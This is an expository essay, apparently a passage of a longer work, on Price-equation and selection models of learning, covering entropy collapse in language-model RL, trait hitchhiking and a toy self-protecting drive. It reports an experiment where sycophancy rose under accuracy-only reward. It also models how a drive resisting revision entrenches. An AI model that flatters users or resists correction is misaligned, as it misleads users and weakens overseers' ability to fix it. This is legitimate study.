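Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the same decomposition to the training of networks. The covariance of growth and trait equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of growth on the trait. Selection can therefore move an average quickly if the slope is steep or if the trait varies widely. With several traits the variance becomes a matrix *M* and the slopes become a vector *f*. Frank writes any update of the average traits θ as

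change in θ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ,

where *f* is the force, *M* the metric, *b* the bias and ξ random noise with an average of zero.

| | In a population of drives | In gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Force *f* | slope of growth factor on trait | gradient of performance with respect to the weights |
| Metric *M* | variances and covariances of the traits | the step size, equal in every direction |
| Bias *b* | transmission, including revision | zero in the basic method, momentum in some others |
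| Noise ξ | sampling drift | the random choice of training examples in the stochastic version |

Other training methods change one or more of these terms. Natural gradient changes the metric. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, adds momentum and gives each weight its own step size based on its past gradients.

But the metric has a different origin in each column. In a population, it is the existing variation, and selection cannot move the average in a direction where nothing varies. Gradient descent updates a single set of weights, with a step size chosen by the engineer, and can follow the gradient in a direction that no existing variant represents. Frank connects the two cases by letting the population shrink towards its average, until slopes become gradients and some other measure of geometry replaces the variance. So an update of the form *Mf* is not evidence that a network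 contains competing drives.

### Entropy and side effects in language models

A covariance formula also appears in research on why language models lose variety during reinforcement learning. At each step a model assigns probabilities to possible tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training often reduces the entropy of these probabilities sharply, so the model stops exploring.

The formula follows from the Price equation if we score each token by −ln *x*ᵢ, because the average of this trait is the entropy. The selection term is then −Cov(*w*, ln *x*)/*W*. A transmission term also arises, because each token's score changes along with its probability, but it shrinks with the square of the step size and small updates allow us to ignore it. Under a softmax, relative growth is approximately the change in an option's score, Δ*y*, minus the average change. This leaves

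change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln *x*, Δ*y*).

*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the same result by expanding the entropy directly in the scores. With step size η, Δ*y* is η(*r*ᵢ − *R*) under natural policy gradient and η*x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*) under ordinary policy gradient.

With the cook's rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 and shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, natural policy gradient raises entropy by about 0.11η, because tasting is the best method and the rarest. Once tasting dominates, the covariance turns positive and entropy falls. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a reward that makes the covariance positive from the start. When a model is rewarded according to the probability it already gives its own answer, every update reduces entropy, whether or not the answer is right.

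Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raising one token's score increases entropy *H*, a measure of variety, if the token's probability is below e^(−*H*), and reduces it if the probability is above. At the cook's starting shares this threshold is 0.41, so encouraging tasting or smelling increases variety, while encouraging looking reduces it.

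Tests of the formula in real training have given mixed results. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, report that covariances and entropy changes "matched exactly", with the covariance mostly positive throughout training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, recorded both versions of the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found generally small rank correlations with the entropy changes. They suspect the optimiser, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained the model with AdamW, a variant of Adam. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the simple result holds for a softmax with a separate score for each option, and that the corresponding expression for a transformer,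 the usual architecture of a language model, is much more complex.

The algebra therefore closely resembles that of selection among drives, but the interpretation carries over only loosely. The units are tokens at one point in a text, and the small transmission term results from how we defined the trait, not from revision. A fall in entropy shows that the model is concentrating probability on fewer tokens, but the same fall could accompany the rise of any of several drives.

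Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the full Price equation to traits of a model's answers. They rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct arithmetic, but each question included a user's hint, and the hints were right 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. They measured sycophancy by checking whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer. One of three copies ended up following almost every wrong hint when hints were right 50 percent of the time, as did two of three at both 75 and 90 percent. In every condition, the covariance estimate came within 0.016 of the measured change.

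A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a larger model during training on word problems. The covariance estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. However, the trait values could not change in either experiment. A sycophantic answer remains sycophantic whichever version of the model writes it, and in the second experiment the researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. They removed transmission to isolate selection, so their results do not test the transmission term, through which self-protection works.

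### An identity needs a model of fitness

One objection to these close fits is that the Price equation holds for any before-and-after comparison, so data cannot refute it and it predicts nothing by itself. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law". Frank concedes that when the equation is used only to describe change, fitness is just the new frequency divided by the old one, which makes the rule of change a tautology.

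The objection is correct. The estimate behind the 0.98 correlation already used the outcome of the update, because Soubki and colleagues computed each answer's growth from its probability under both the old and the updated model. The correlation shows that a limited sample of answers is enough to account for the change accurately. The researchers say that forecasting would require a further assumption about how the model and its traits evolve. Their data on features show why. A feature's initial correlation with reward generally indicated whether the feature would rise or fall, but most of this change was over by the third to fifth update, while accuracy kept improving.

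The example with A and P does make predictions, because we fixed the growth factors and revision rates in advance. They imply that in the next round A will gain 0.013 by selection and lose 0.047 in transmission. The first round's totals alone are not enough to calculate these changes. If a real learner departed from these numbers, the assumed growth factors or revision rates would be wrong, but the Price equation would still hold.

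Frank describes the split as the product rule of calculus applied to finite differences, where one factor changes while the other is held constant, and then the other changes. To say that selection *caused* the first part, we also have to assume that the factors could vary separately. This is easy to assume for P, because we altered its revision rate at will. In a real learner, blocking criticism might also change how much reward a habit earns, and then self-protection would affect both terms.

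### The split depends on the units

The size of each term depends on what we count as a drive, even when the facts are the same. In the round from the table, A gained 0.012 by selection. If an observer cannot tell A from P and treats them as one drive, "kitchen habits", of which A makes up half, there is only one unit and the selection term is zero. The whole fall in A's share, 0.040, then counts as transmission.

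Another observer might record only A and P and count revised influence as dead. The growth factors are then the retained growths, 0.990 and 1.029, and A's share of what remains falls from 0.500 to 0.490, entirely through selection. The same evening's learning therefore involved selection for A, no selection, or selection against A, depending on the units and on whether revision counts as change or as death. All three descriptions are accurate, but only the one that separates growth from revision shows whether a drive grows more or is revised less.

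Grouping can preserve this information. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) shows that for any division of the tokens into two groups, the covariance behind an entropy change splits exactly into one term for each group and one for the movement of probability between them. An analyst who keeps all three terms can regroup the tokens without changing the total, but still has to choose the division.

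When the units are a language model's answers, as in the sycophancy experiment, an answer's traits never change, so transmission is zero by definition. If a disposition inside the model resisted revision, the answers it produces would keep more of their probability, and this would appear in the Price equation as selection, just as if those answers had earned more reward.

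## Whether the drives of a brain or a trained network form a Darwinian population

An analyst can write a Price equation for a cook's habits, a language model's answers or a basket of apples, so doing so doesn't show that any of them evolves by natural selection. Natural selection requires a particular kind of population, and whether drives form one depends on how a drive at one time gives rise to the drive at a later time.

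### What a Darwinian population requires

Drives easily meet two of Lewontin's three conditions, variation and differences in fitness, but the third, heredity, is harder to meet. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* quotes Lewontin as requiring "a correlation between parents and offspring" in what each contributes to later generations. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* defines heredity more precisely as the fraction of the differences among individuals that stems from differences among their parents. To measure that fraction for a drive such as tasting, we would have to identify its offspring. If tasting has an influence of 20 units on Monday and 24 on Tuesday, the old units may have produced four new ones, or a single habit may have grown.

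Botanists face the same problem with quaking aspen, in which hundreds or thousands of apparent trees can grow from one root system (Godfrey-Smith 2009, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). The aspen reproduces if we count trunks, but if we count genetic individuals it only grows, much as an oak adds branches. Godfrey-Smith starts from the ordinary idea that parents reproduce when they are the main cause of a new individual of the same kind. Every part of this definition has borderline cases in nature, so he treats reproduction as a matter of degree.

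The other criteria in the account are also matters of degree. A population comes closer to the Darwinian ideal if offspring inherit traits faithfully, and if reproductive success depends on intrinsic features rather than on circumstances such as location. Suppose the head chef visits the kitchen only on soup nights. Soup-making habits then earn praise that meat-roasting habits never get, regardless of which are better, so changes in the habits' shares mostly reflect the chef's schedule.

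Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes kinds of reproduction. A bacterium reproduces with its own machinery, an animal consists of cells that can reproduce, and a virus relies on the machinery of its host. A drive could at best resemble the virus, because the learning process would have to do the copying. Godfrey-Smith calls parts *de-Darwinised* when the whole they belong to restricts their competition, as a body restricts competition among its cells. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* cites a judgement that the cells in a body still meet the minimal requirements for natural selection but are not a paradigm case.

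### Synapses, circuits, tendencies and memories

Synapses, the connections between neurons, vary in strength, and some last much longer than others. But a new synapse has no parent synapse to inherit its strength from. Its success also depends heavily on its neighbours, since a common form of learning strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides fire together. Synapses therefore score low on heredity and intrinsic fitness. They are not de-Darwinised, because they were never able to reproduce independently.

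Circuits are difficult to count as individuals because the same neurons can take part in several of them, so a circuit has no clear boundary. When learning strengthens a circuit, it usually gives that same circuit more influence. The circuit would have offspring only if something built a second circuit on the same plan.

The tendency to perform an action is easier to measure, as a probability. But that probability can follow the replicator equation without any parents or offspring, as it does under Cross's rule, because the same option remains available from round to round. McDowell's simulated organisms do have parent and offspring behaviours, but only because the program creates them.

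Stored memories come closest to reproducing. Recalling a memory produces a pattern of activity that a second network, if exposed to it, could store. The original would survive, the copy would have a definite source, and any copying error could pass to further copies. The second network would receive the memory's structure but none of its material, which Godfrey-Smith calls *formal reproduction*. Whether brains do this is disputed.

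### Neural Darwinism and neuronal replicators

The neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that selection shapes the brain. According to the summary of their theories in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, neuronal groups compete for stimulation and reward, and this competition produces a second, more proficient repertoire of groups. Edelman's version is called *neural Darwinism*. Such models can explain many things, including how animals form categories and learn from reward.

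Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, accept that developing brains prune surplus neurons and connections, as experiments have confirmed. They object that neural Darwinism describes only one round of variation and selection, even if that round takes years. In evolution, the winners leave varied offspring, and selection then acts on those. Later research found repeated rounds of neuron addition and loss during development, and synapses that come and go throughout life. This provides new variation but not copying, because a new synapse could appear anywhere without inheriting the design of a successful one.

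The *neuronal replicator hypothesis* adds copying, but its supporters disagree about whether the copied unit is a pattern of activity, a pattern of connections or a path through the network. In some proposals, the brain copies a string of simple states one state at a time, much as cells copy DNA, while in others it copies an entire memory at once.

Szilágyi and colleagues simulated the copying of whole memories with 20 networks of 200 neurons each. Every neuron either fires or stays silent, so a pattern is a string of 200 bits. A network that receives a cue settles on a stored pattern, usually one that resembles the cue. In each generation, all the networks receive noisy copies of the current best pattern, and each returns an output. The program selects the output closest to a target and uses it as the best pattern for the next generation.

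In one experiment, the networks learned nothing after the start. The researchers had stored a series of 20 patterns, one in each network, ranging from the worst to the target. The system could reach the target by passing each output to a network that stored a slightly better pattern. In another experiment, the system could reach a target that no network had stored at the start. In each generation, some of the networks were retrained on noisy copies of the best pattern, and they lost older patterns as they learned new ones.

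Each bit had a 1 percent chance of flipping when copied. The chance of copying all 200 bits exactly was therefore 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, but the average copy had only two errors, few enough for improvements to accumulate.

*Novelty and imitation within the brain* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which neural networks copy signals that change over time. Neighbouring networks compete, and the one with the better output trains the other. Training changes only the connections that read out the learner's signal, and it replaces that signal with an imperfect copy of the teacher's. The signals reproduce, and the networks are slots they can occupy. The population of signals kept and improved its solutions to difficult search problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, as long as neural noise stayed below a sharp error threshold.

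These simulations show that networks can support Darwinian evolution, but there is little evidence that brains do. Szilágyi and colleagues point out that experimenters have found one component, networks that settle on stored patterns, in the visual cortex of awake mice. Nobody has demonstrated the copying loop in a brain. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* stated in 2015 that the hypothesis had not been verified experimentally, and in 2021 Czégel and colleagues still described the neural counterparts of replication, selection and heritable variation as unknown.

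Even if a copying loop were confirmed, it might not copy drives. The patterns in both models are candidate solutions to the problem at hand. A drive such as a fear of dogs lasts for years and influences how a person solves many problems, and the brain could evolve solutions this way without ever copying the fear.

### Selection by persistence alone

Selection may not need reproduction. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay while its quartz remains, so the surviving grains are tougher on average than the original grains. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, counts this as a weak form of natural selection. In Bourrat's simplest simulation, 5,000 entities each have a fixed chance of surviving each round, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. After *n* rounds, we should expect 5,000 × 0.99ⁿ/(*n* + 1) survivors, with an average survival chance of 0.99(*n* + 1)/(*n*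 + 2).

| Rounds | Expected survivors | Average survival chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 411 | 0.908 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.980 |

Selection almost doubles the average, but no entity ever exceeds 0.99, and the population dies out.

Adding mutation helps only a little. Without reproduction, a useful mutation stays in one entity, and the next improvement would have to occur in that same entity. If a thousand copies carried the first mutation, the second would be a thousand times more likely to occur in a carrier. Bourrat concedes that complex adaptations are nearly impossible in a population that doesn't reproduce, barring great luck or enormous numbers. In further simulations, when entities had offspring that couldn't reproduce, this only delayed extinction. Once offspring inherited the ability to reproduce, the population could maintain itself. Bourrat concludes that heredity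 can be a product of selection rather than a condition for it.

The philosophers Mathieu Charbonneau and François Papale go further and say that even complex adaptation doesn't require parents and offspring. Zhang and Li (2025) explain in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* that, on this view, a population needs memory, so that changes in its make-up last, and regeneration, to replace the members it loses. A learner might qualify, because tonight's mixture of habits starts from last night's and practice renews it.

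Zhang and Li reply that the biological examples all fail. One of these is the prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold in the same way. Charbonneau argues that prions multiply without parents, because existing prions contribute no material to new proteins. Zhang and Li answer that an existing prion is still a parent because it causes the new one to take its shape. Their reply is convincing for prions, but they limit it to biology and leave cultural evolution open, so it doesn't rule out multiplication without parents in learning.

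Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, dispenses with the population as well. Arthur's conditions apply to a single entity: its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation stays below an error threshold. The model resembles a combination lock with 23 letter wheels that opens for only one phrase. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need around 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. Now suppose that each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter. With *L* wheels and a chance *p* of matching a given wheel on each spin, the average search takes

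Matching all the wheels takes an average of *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) spins if they must match in a fixed order, and about (ln *L* + 0.577)/*p* spins if they can match in any order.

With 23 wheels of 26 letters each, finding the phrase takes 576 spins, or less than ten minutes, if the letters must be matched in a fixed order, and about 97 spins if they can be matched in any order. A large population can't make up for failing to keep the matches, since a billion locks with a billion random spins each would find a phrase of only about 12 letters.

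Persistence can therefore build something complex if variation keeps arising and earlier gains last. Quartz doesn't meet the first condition, because weathering only sorts grains that already exist. A lock whose matched wheels kept slipping wouldn't meet the second, because it would lose matches as fast as it gained them.

However, selection in this model acts on the states of the whole lock, and its wheels do not compete with one another. The model could explain how the cook's whole repertoire comes to suit a kitchen, but not how one habit spreads at the expense of the rest. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* makes a related objection in the debate over whether the biosphere as a whole adapts. It accepts that selection can act through persistence alone, but argues that selection still requires a population of things that vary.

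Arthur also counts neural network training as cumulative selection, with the weights as features and the learning rate as the rate of variation. The fit is loose because Arthur's conditions require random variation. In ordinary training, only the choice of examples is random, and each step already points towards a lower error on those examples.

### Competing circles in a small network

Representations that do the same job are a better place to look for competition inside a trained network. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks on modular addition. The network learns to give the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*, which is like adding hours on a clock with *p* hours.

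Such networks solve the task by arranging the numbers in circles. A circle of frequency *k* places the number *t* at an angle of 2π*kt*/*p*, so neighbouring numbers are *k* steps apart. There are (*p* − 1)/2 distinct circles, or 29 if *p* is 59. A network starts with random weights that contain a faint trace of every circle. The researchers measured each circle's strength, called its *signal*, throughout training. Only three to five circles survived, and the rest faded almost to zero. This is partly because of weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, so a circle disappears unless training keeps strengthening it.

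Across ten sets of starting weights with 50 runs each, a circle's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with its survival rate. Raising one circle's initial signal far above the others made it survive almost every time, and lowering it far below them made it survive only rarely. Circles that grew faster (or shrank less) in the first few steps also did better. Together, initial signal and early growth predicted survival with 83.8 percent accuracy. Networks with more room to represent each number kept more circles, as a larger habitat might support more species.

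The circles also depend on one another. When the researchers removed all but one circle from a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two circles it still made large errors, and with three it made almost none. The circles therefore compete for capacity but also work together in the computation, and a circle's value depends on which others are present.

Ding and colleagues tried to fit equations to the signals. They began with a generalised form of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe predators and prey and include products such as *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. The fit looked excellent, but the equations had so many free parameters that predicted paths soon became unstable. A simpler linear form worked better:

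d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ.

This equation partly resembles a model of selection and revision. If each circle grew only in proportion to its own signal, the equation would reduce to d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the circles' shares of the total signal would follow the replicator equation exactly. A positive *a*ᵢⱼ between two different circles could represent revision of one into the other. But some pairs in the fitted equations compete, which requires a negative *a*ᵢⱼ, and revision can't make one circle shrink just because another is large. The constant *b*ᵢ doesn't fit either, since it lets a circle grow from nothing.

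The initial signal also mattered more here than it does when growth factors are constant. A head start often decided the outcome, rather than only delaying the fastest grower's takeover. The same can happen under ordinary policy gradient, which reinforces common actions faster.

Training sorts the circles, and some displace others. But circles have no offspring, and the arithmetic determines every possible frequency before training begins. The experiment is good evidence for competition by persistence inside a network, but it covers only one toy task, and the circles are ways of representing numbers rather than drives.

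### Pruning neurons by selection

Shah and Khan (2026) treat neurons as the competitors in *Pruning as Evolution*. Engineers often prune a trained network by deleting neurons it can do without, which Shah and Khan propose to treat as extinction. They give each neuron a *mass* that starts at 1 and multiplies the neuron's weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights, while a separate update changes the masses according to the replicator equation. A neuron's fitness is the size of the effect a small change in its mass would have on the network's error, minus a small penalty on the mass.

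The test used a network with 768 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Deleting the 35 percent of neurons with the lowest masses reduced accuracy from about 98 percent to 95.5 percent, and deleting half reduced it to about 88 percent. A version with a mutation term performed almost the same. All results are from a single random seed.

The experiment doesn't show that training is a process of selection, because the researchers added the replicator equation themselves. No neurons went extinct, either. Deleting every neuron with a mass below 0.6 removed none, so each still had at least three fifths of its starting mass when training ended. The fitness measure also ignores the direction of a neuron's effect, so a neuron that increases the error can score as highly as one that reduces it. Masses updated by the replicator equation may be useful for ranking neurons, but they provide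 little evidence about what happens in networks without them.

### Gradient descent and selection on whole networks

A more general argument is that gradient descent is already selection, or nearly so. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyse a method that trains a network without computing gradients. The method adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to each weight. It keeps the change if the error *U* falls, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ*U*) if the error rises by Δ*U*. A larger β means stricter selection.

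For tiny mutations, the average result is a gradient step. Mutations are equally likely in opposite directions, so without selection they would cancel out. A mutation ε changes the error by approximately ε·∇*U*, where ∇*U* is the gradient. Selection accepts all the downhill mutations but rejects a fraction of the uphill ones, approximately βε·∇*U*. Averaging over what remains gives, for each weight *x*ᵢ,

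d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −(βσ²/2) ∂*U*/∂*x*ᵢ + random noise.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise that averages out over many runs. Whitelam and colleagues checked the strictest case, in which selection rejects every increase in error, by training a network of 90 weights to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs varied widely, but the average of 1,000 runs closely followed the corresponding form of gradient descent.

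The average step of a larger population also points along the gradient under further assumptions: fitness is a fixed, smooth function of continuous traits, mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, and each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* describes gradient descent as the limiting behaviour of evolution, and backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, as a vastly more efficient way to calculate the same update. Real populations violate most of these assumptions. Several mutants usually compete at once, and their fitness often depends on which others are present.

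The two processes share only an average direction, so "equivalence" is too strong a word for this result. If σ is 0.01, β is 10 and the slope in some direction is 1, the average step is 0.0005, while the random step is typically 0.01, twenty times as large. Steady progress takes around 400 rounds to match the accumulated noise. The noise also has a different structure, because random mutations move each weight independently, whereas the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples, so if the same examples always move two weights together, the random changes in those weights are correlated too.

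Selection and gradient descent also differ in step size. Under the strictest selection, the average step is equally long on gentle and steep slopes, whereas plain gradient descent takes shorter steps on gentler slopes. Engineers also use steps far too large for the small-mutation limit to hold exactly, and they choose between optimisers because the differences affect the outcome. The gradient's appearance in the limit is unsurprising, because when mutations favour no direction and are too small for curvature to matter, only the slope can give the average step a direction. The same would be true of almost any method that samples nearby points and prefers the better ones.

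For drives, the more important difference between backpropagation and selection is how they assign credit. Backpropagation calculates how changing each weight separately would affect the error, and adjusts every weight accordingly. Selection keeps or rejects a whole variant, so a harmful change to one weight can survive because the same variant contains a better change, and a useful change can be lost along with a harmful one.

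An invented example shows how this could affect a drive's ability to protect itself. Suppose that a network stores the same setting in two weights, *a* and *b*, and performs very badly if they disagree. Both start at 1, although a setting of 2 would be better:

*U* = (2 − (*a* + *b*)/2)² + 1000(*a* − *b*)².

The starting error is 1. A mutation that raises only *a* to 1.1 increases the error to 10.9, so selection would eliminate it. If both weights mutate independently from the duplicated setting with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 3 percent of mutations reduce the error. Gradient descent reduces it on the first step. The penalty is flat as long as the weights agree, so the slope is −1 for both, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves both to 1.1 and lowers the error to 0.81.

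The small-mutation result implies that the protection against selection also weakens when mutations are much smaller, although neither a brain nor a training program ever takes infinitely small steps. A defence that works against random revision may therefore fail against gradient descent, and biological examples of self-protection can't establish on their own that a trained network would have the same defences.

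### A verdict for each candidate

The equation for retained growth, *w*(1 − *u*), doesn't require a Darwinian population. It requires only that each drive gain influence in proportion to what it already has and lose a steady fraction to revision. A drive can meet both conditions by growing without reproducing, as a bank balance does when it earns compound interest. But such a drive can't spread improved copies of itself, so complex adaptation would have to come from changes to the learner as a whole.

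| Candidate unit | What its offspring would be | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | None, since new synapses don't inherit from old ones | Selection by persistence, with success that depends mostly on neighbours |
| Circuit | A second circuit on the same plan, which learning doesn't normally build | Grows and persists, but has unclear boundaries and is not Darwinian |
| Action tendency | None, since the same option stays available | Can follow the replicator equation without being Darwinian |
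| Stored memory or activity pattern | A copy in another network | Darwinian in simulations, unconfirmed in brains |
| Circle in modular addition | None, since arithmetic fixes the list of circles | Competition by persistence, combined with cooperation |
| Neuron with a mass | None | Follows a selection rule that the researchers imposed |
| Complete set of weights | A mutated copy, if the training method makes one | Darwinian if many copies compete, but not under ordinary gradient descent |
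| Drive | None known, since it consists of circuits and tendencies | Can gain and lose share, but there is no good evidence that it reproduces |

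## When a self-protecting drive spreads and when it takes over

The self-protecting drive P grows more slowly than the ordinary drive A (1.05 versus 1.10 per round), but it can displace A because it loses less to revision (2 percent versus 10 percent). P can outgrow A from any starting share, but it never takes over the learner completely. If its protection works only once P already has influence, P can't begin to spread.

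### The invasion condition

After one round, each drive's new share is its old share times its retained growth, divided by the average growth factor. If we divide P's new share by A's, the average cancels:

new ratio of P to A = old ratio × [*w*ₚ(1 − *u*ₚ)] / [*w*ₐ(1 − *u*ₐ)].

The ratio changes by the same factor in every round, so P gains on A exactly when

*w*ₚ(1 − *u*ₚ) > *w*ₐ(1 − *u*ₐ).

This is the *invasion condition*. It doesn't depend on the drives' shares, so a drive that can gain from a share of one half can also gain from one in a million. In the running example, the ratio of P's share to the other drive's grows by a factor of 1.029/0.990, or about 1.039, each round. If P starts with 1 percent of their combined share, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1 for the two to be equal, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.029/0.990), or about 119 rounds, which is about four months of evenings for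 the cook.

The condition also tells us how much reward P can give up for its protection. If P's growth factor is a fraction *c* below A's, P still gains as long as

*c* < (*u*ₐ − *u*ₚ)/(1 − *u*ₚ) = 0.08/0.98 = 8.2 percent.

P's actual disadvantage is 4.5 percent, which is less than the most it could have without losing, but only because A's revision rate is high. If revision took only 3 percent of A in each round, that limit would be about 1 percent, and P would lose at its present disadvantage.

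### Spreading without fixation

Gaining on A is different from gaining influence over the cook. We can follow the shares of A, P and the pool, starting with 99 percent A, 1 percent P and an empty pool.

| Round | A | P | Unorganised pool | P's fraction of A and P together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| 20 | 28.8% | 0.6% | 70.6% | 2% |
| 119 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 50% |
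| 288 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Eventually | 0.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 100% |

P's share of the whole learner falls at first because, while A dominates, total influence grows by almost 10 percent a round and P grows by only 2.9 percent. Meanwhile A loses influence to the pool, as it would without P, because its retained growth of 0.990 is below the pool's 1.000. When P's share equals A's, the two together hold only about 7 percent of the influence, so most of P's later rise comes from the pool's share.

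P can persist against the pool only if its retained growth exceeds 1.000, which limits its growth penalty to 7.2 percent. At a penalty between 7.2 and 8.2 percent, P would still increase relative to A, but both would shrink toward zero.

Once A is gone, we can calculate where P settles. With P at share *x*, the average growth factor is 1 + 0.05*x*. P's share holds steady when its retained growth equals this average, so

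*x* = (1.029 − 1)/(1.05 − 1) = 0.58.

P eliminates its rival but falls far short of fixation because its share settles at a mutation-selection balance, where selection adds 0.012 in each round and revision removes 0.012. Halving P's revision rate to 0.01 would raise that share to 79 percent, but only a rate of zero would raise it to 100 percent.

Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, reaches the same conclusion for two versions of a gene that mutate into each other. The better version reaches fixation only if the mutation rate is zero, because otherwise mutation keeps recreating the worse one. When we apply that model to the cook, P settles at 73 percent if 2 percent of the pool turns back into P each round, as if the cook sometimes relapsed into brushing off complaints.

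This return flow matters more when chance is involved. Bull and colleagues point out that in a finite population without back mutation, random events will eventually eliminate even a type that selection favours. Without relapses, P's 58 percent would last a long time but not forever.

### Protection that needs influence to work

So far P's revision rate has been the same at every share, which may be unrealistic. A habit of brushing off complaints can't block much criticism if it governs one evening in a hundred, because the cook listens on the other ninety-nine.

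Suppose instead that P's revision rate is 0.10 − 0.08*x*, where *x* is now P's fraction of A and P together. A rare P is revised as often as A, and a P without rivals has its old rate of 0.02. Its retained growth becomes

1.05 × (0.90 + 0.08*x*) = 0.945 + 0.084*x*.

This exceeds A's 0.990 only if *x* is above 0.045/0.084, or about 54 percent. Below that threshold P's fraction shrinks, halving roughly every 15 rounds when it is near zero. Above the threshold P's fraction grows, which improves its protection and makes it grow faster. Such a drive can therefore entrench itself once it is common enough, but it cannot spread when it is rare.

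Something else would have to push P above the threshold, such as a few months under a head chef who rewards stubbornness. The habit stays after that chef leaves because by then it blocks enough criticism to maintain itself. Two cooks with the same growth factors and revision rules could therefore end up with different drives if their histories differ. Wilke warns that the standard results of mutation-selection theory do not apply when fitness depends on how common each type is.

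Researchers have measured such a threshold in bacteria. Some strains of *E. coli* produce a toxin that kills sensitive rivals, but making it lowers their own fitness. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution* describes experiments by Chao and Levin in which producers invaded from a frequency of 0.001 on agar plates but needed about 0.1 in shaken broth. On agar, the toxin builds up around the cells that make it, but in broth it diffuses away, so it helps the producers only once there are many of them. The threshold also depends on how much toxin a strain makes. In the experiments of *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions*, strains that made enough won even when they started out rare.

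The toxin harms competitors but doesn't lower the producers' own mutation rate, so it resembles P only in having a threshold. Still, the agar result suggests how a rare drive might avoid that threshold. Suppose brushing off complaints makes up 90 percent of the cook's behaviour at the grill, and grilling is a twentieth of the job. The habit's overall share is only 4.5 percent. But if only complaints about grilling could change the habit, its 90 percent share at the grill is what matters.

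### The chance that a favoured drive fixes

The invasion condition ignores sampling drift, which can eliminate a rare drive before its advantage has any effect. Biologists often calculate this risk with the Moran process, the baseline in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak, 2026). In each step, one member of a population of *N* reproduces, with a probability proportional to its reproductive rate, and its offspring replaces another member chosen at random. The process ends when all members are of one type.

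If the new type reproduces *r* times as fast as the old one, its next change in number is *r* times as likely to be a gain as a loss. It follows that each additional copy raises the probability of fixation by 1/*r* times as much as the copy before it. The *N* increases must add up to 1, so a single copy has

fixation probability = (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ).

For a neutral type, with *r* equal to 1, every copy contributes equally and the probability is 1/*N*.

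To apply this to the original P, with its constant revision rate, we ignore the pool and set *r* to the ratio of retained growths, 1.039. One copy of P among 100 members then fixes with a probability of about 3.9 percent, against 1 percent for a neutral drive, so P still disappears about 96 times out of 100. It would have to arise about 18 separate times to have an even chance of fixing at least once. In a population of 10, its chance is 11.8 percent against a neutral 10 percent, so the advantage hardly matters. In a population of 1,000, its chance is 3.8 percent against a neutral 0.1 percent.

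Using retained growth here assumes that revised copies of P don't help it spread. Wilke notes that an invader's chances generally depend on the fitness of the whole group of mutants it will produce, some of which may still work.

Pecho and colleagues also studied a type whose advantage grows with its numbers. The offspring of a *replacer* always displaces a member of the other type, whereas ordinary offspring often displace their own type, which leaves the numbers unchanged. If *i* of *N* members are replacers and they reproduce at the same rate as the other type, they are (*N* − 1)/(*N* − *i*) times as likely to gain a member as to lose one. This ratio is 1 for a single replacer, which therefore has no advantage, and rises to 99 when 99 of 100 members are replacers.

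A lone neutral replacer in a population of 100 has about an 8 percent chance of taking over. Once replacers are established, a single ordinary invader has almost no chance of eliminating them (around 2/e⁹⁹). In large populations with rare mutations, replacers dominate in the long run even if they reproduce at little more than 37 percent of the ordinary rate. But slower reproduction creates a threshold they must pass to spread. At 90 percent of the ordinary rate, they tend to decline while they number 10 or fewer out of 100 and to increase above that, so a lone replacer is unlikely to become established.

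### Population size in a learner

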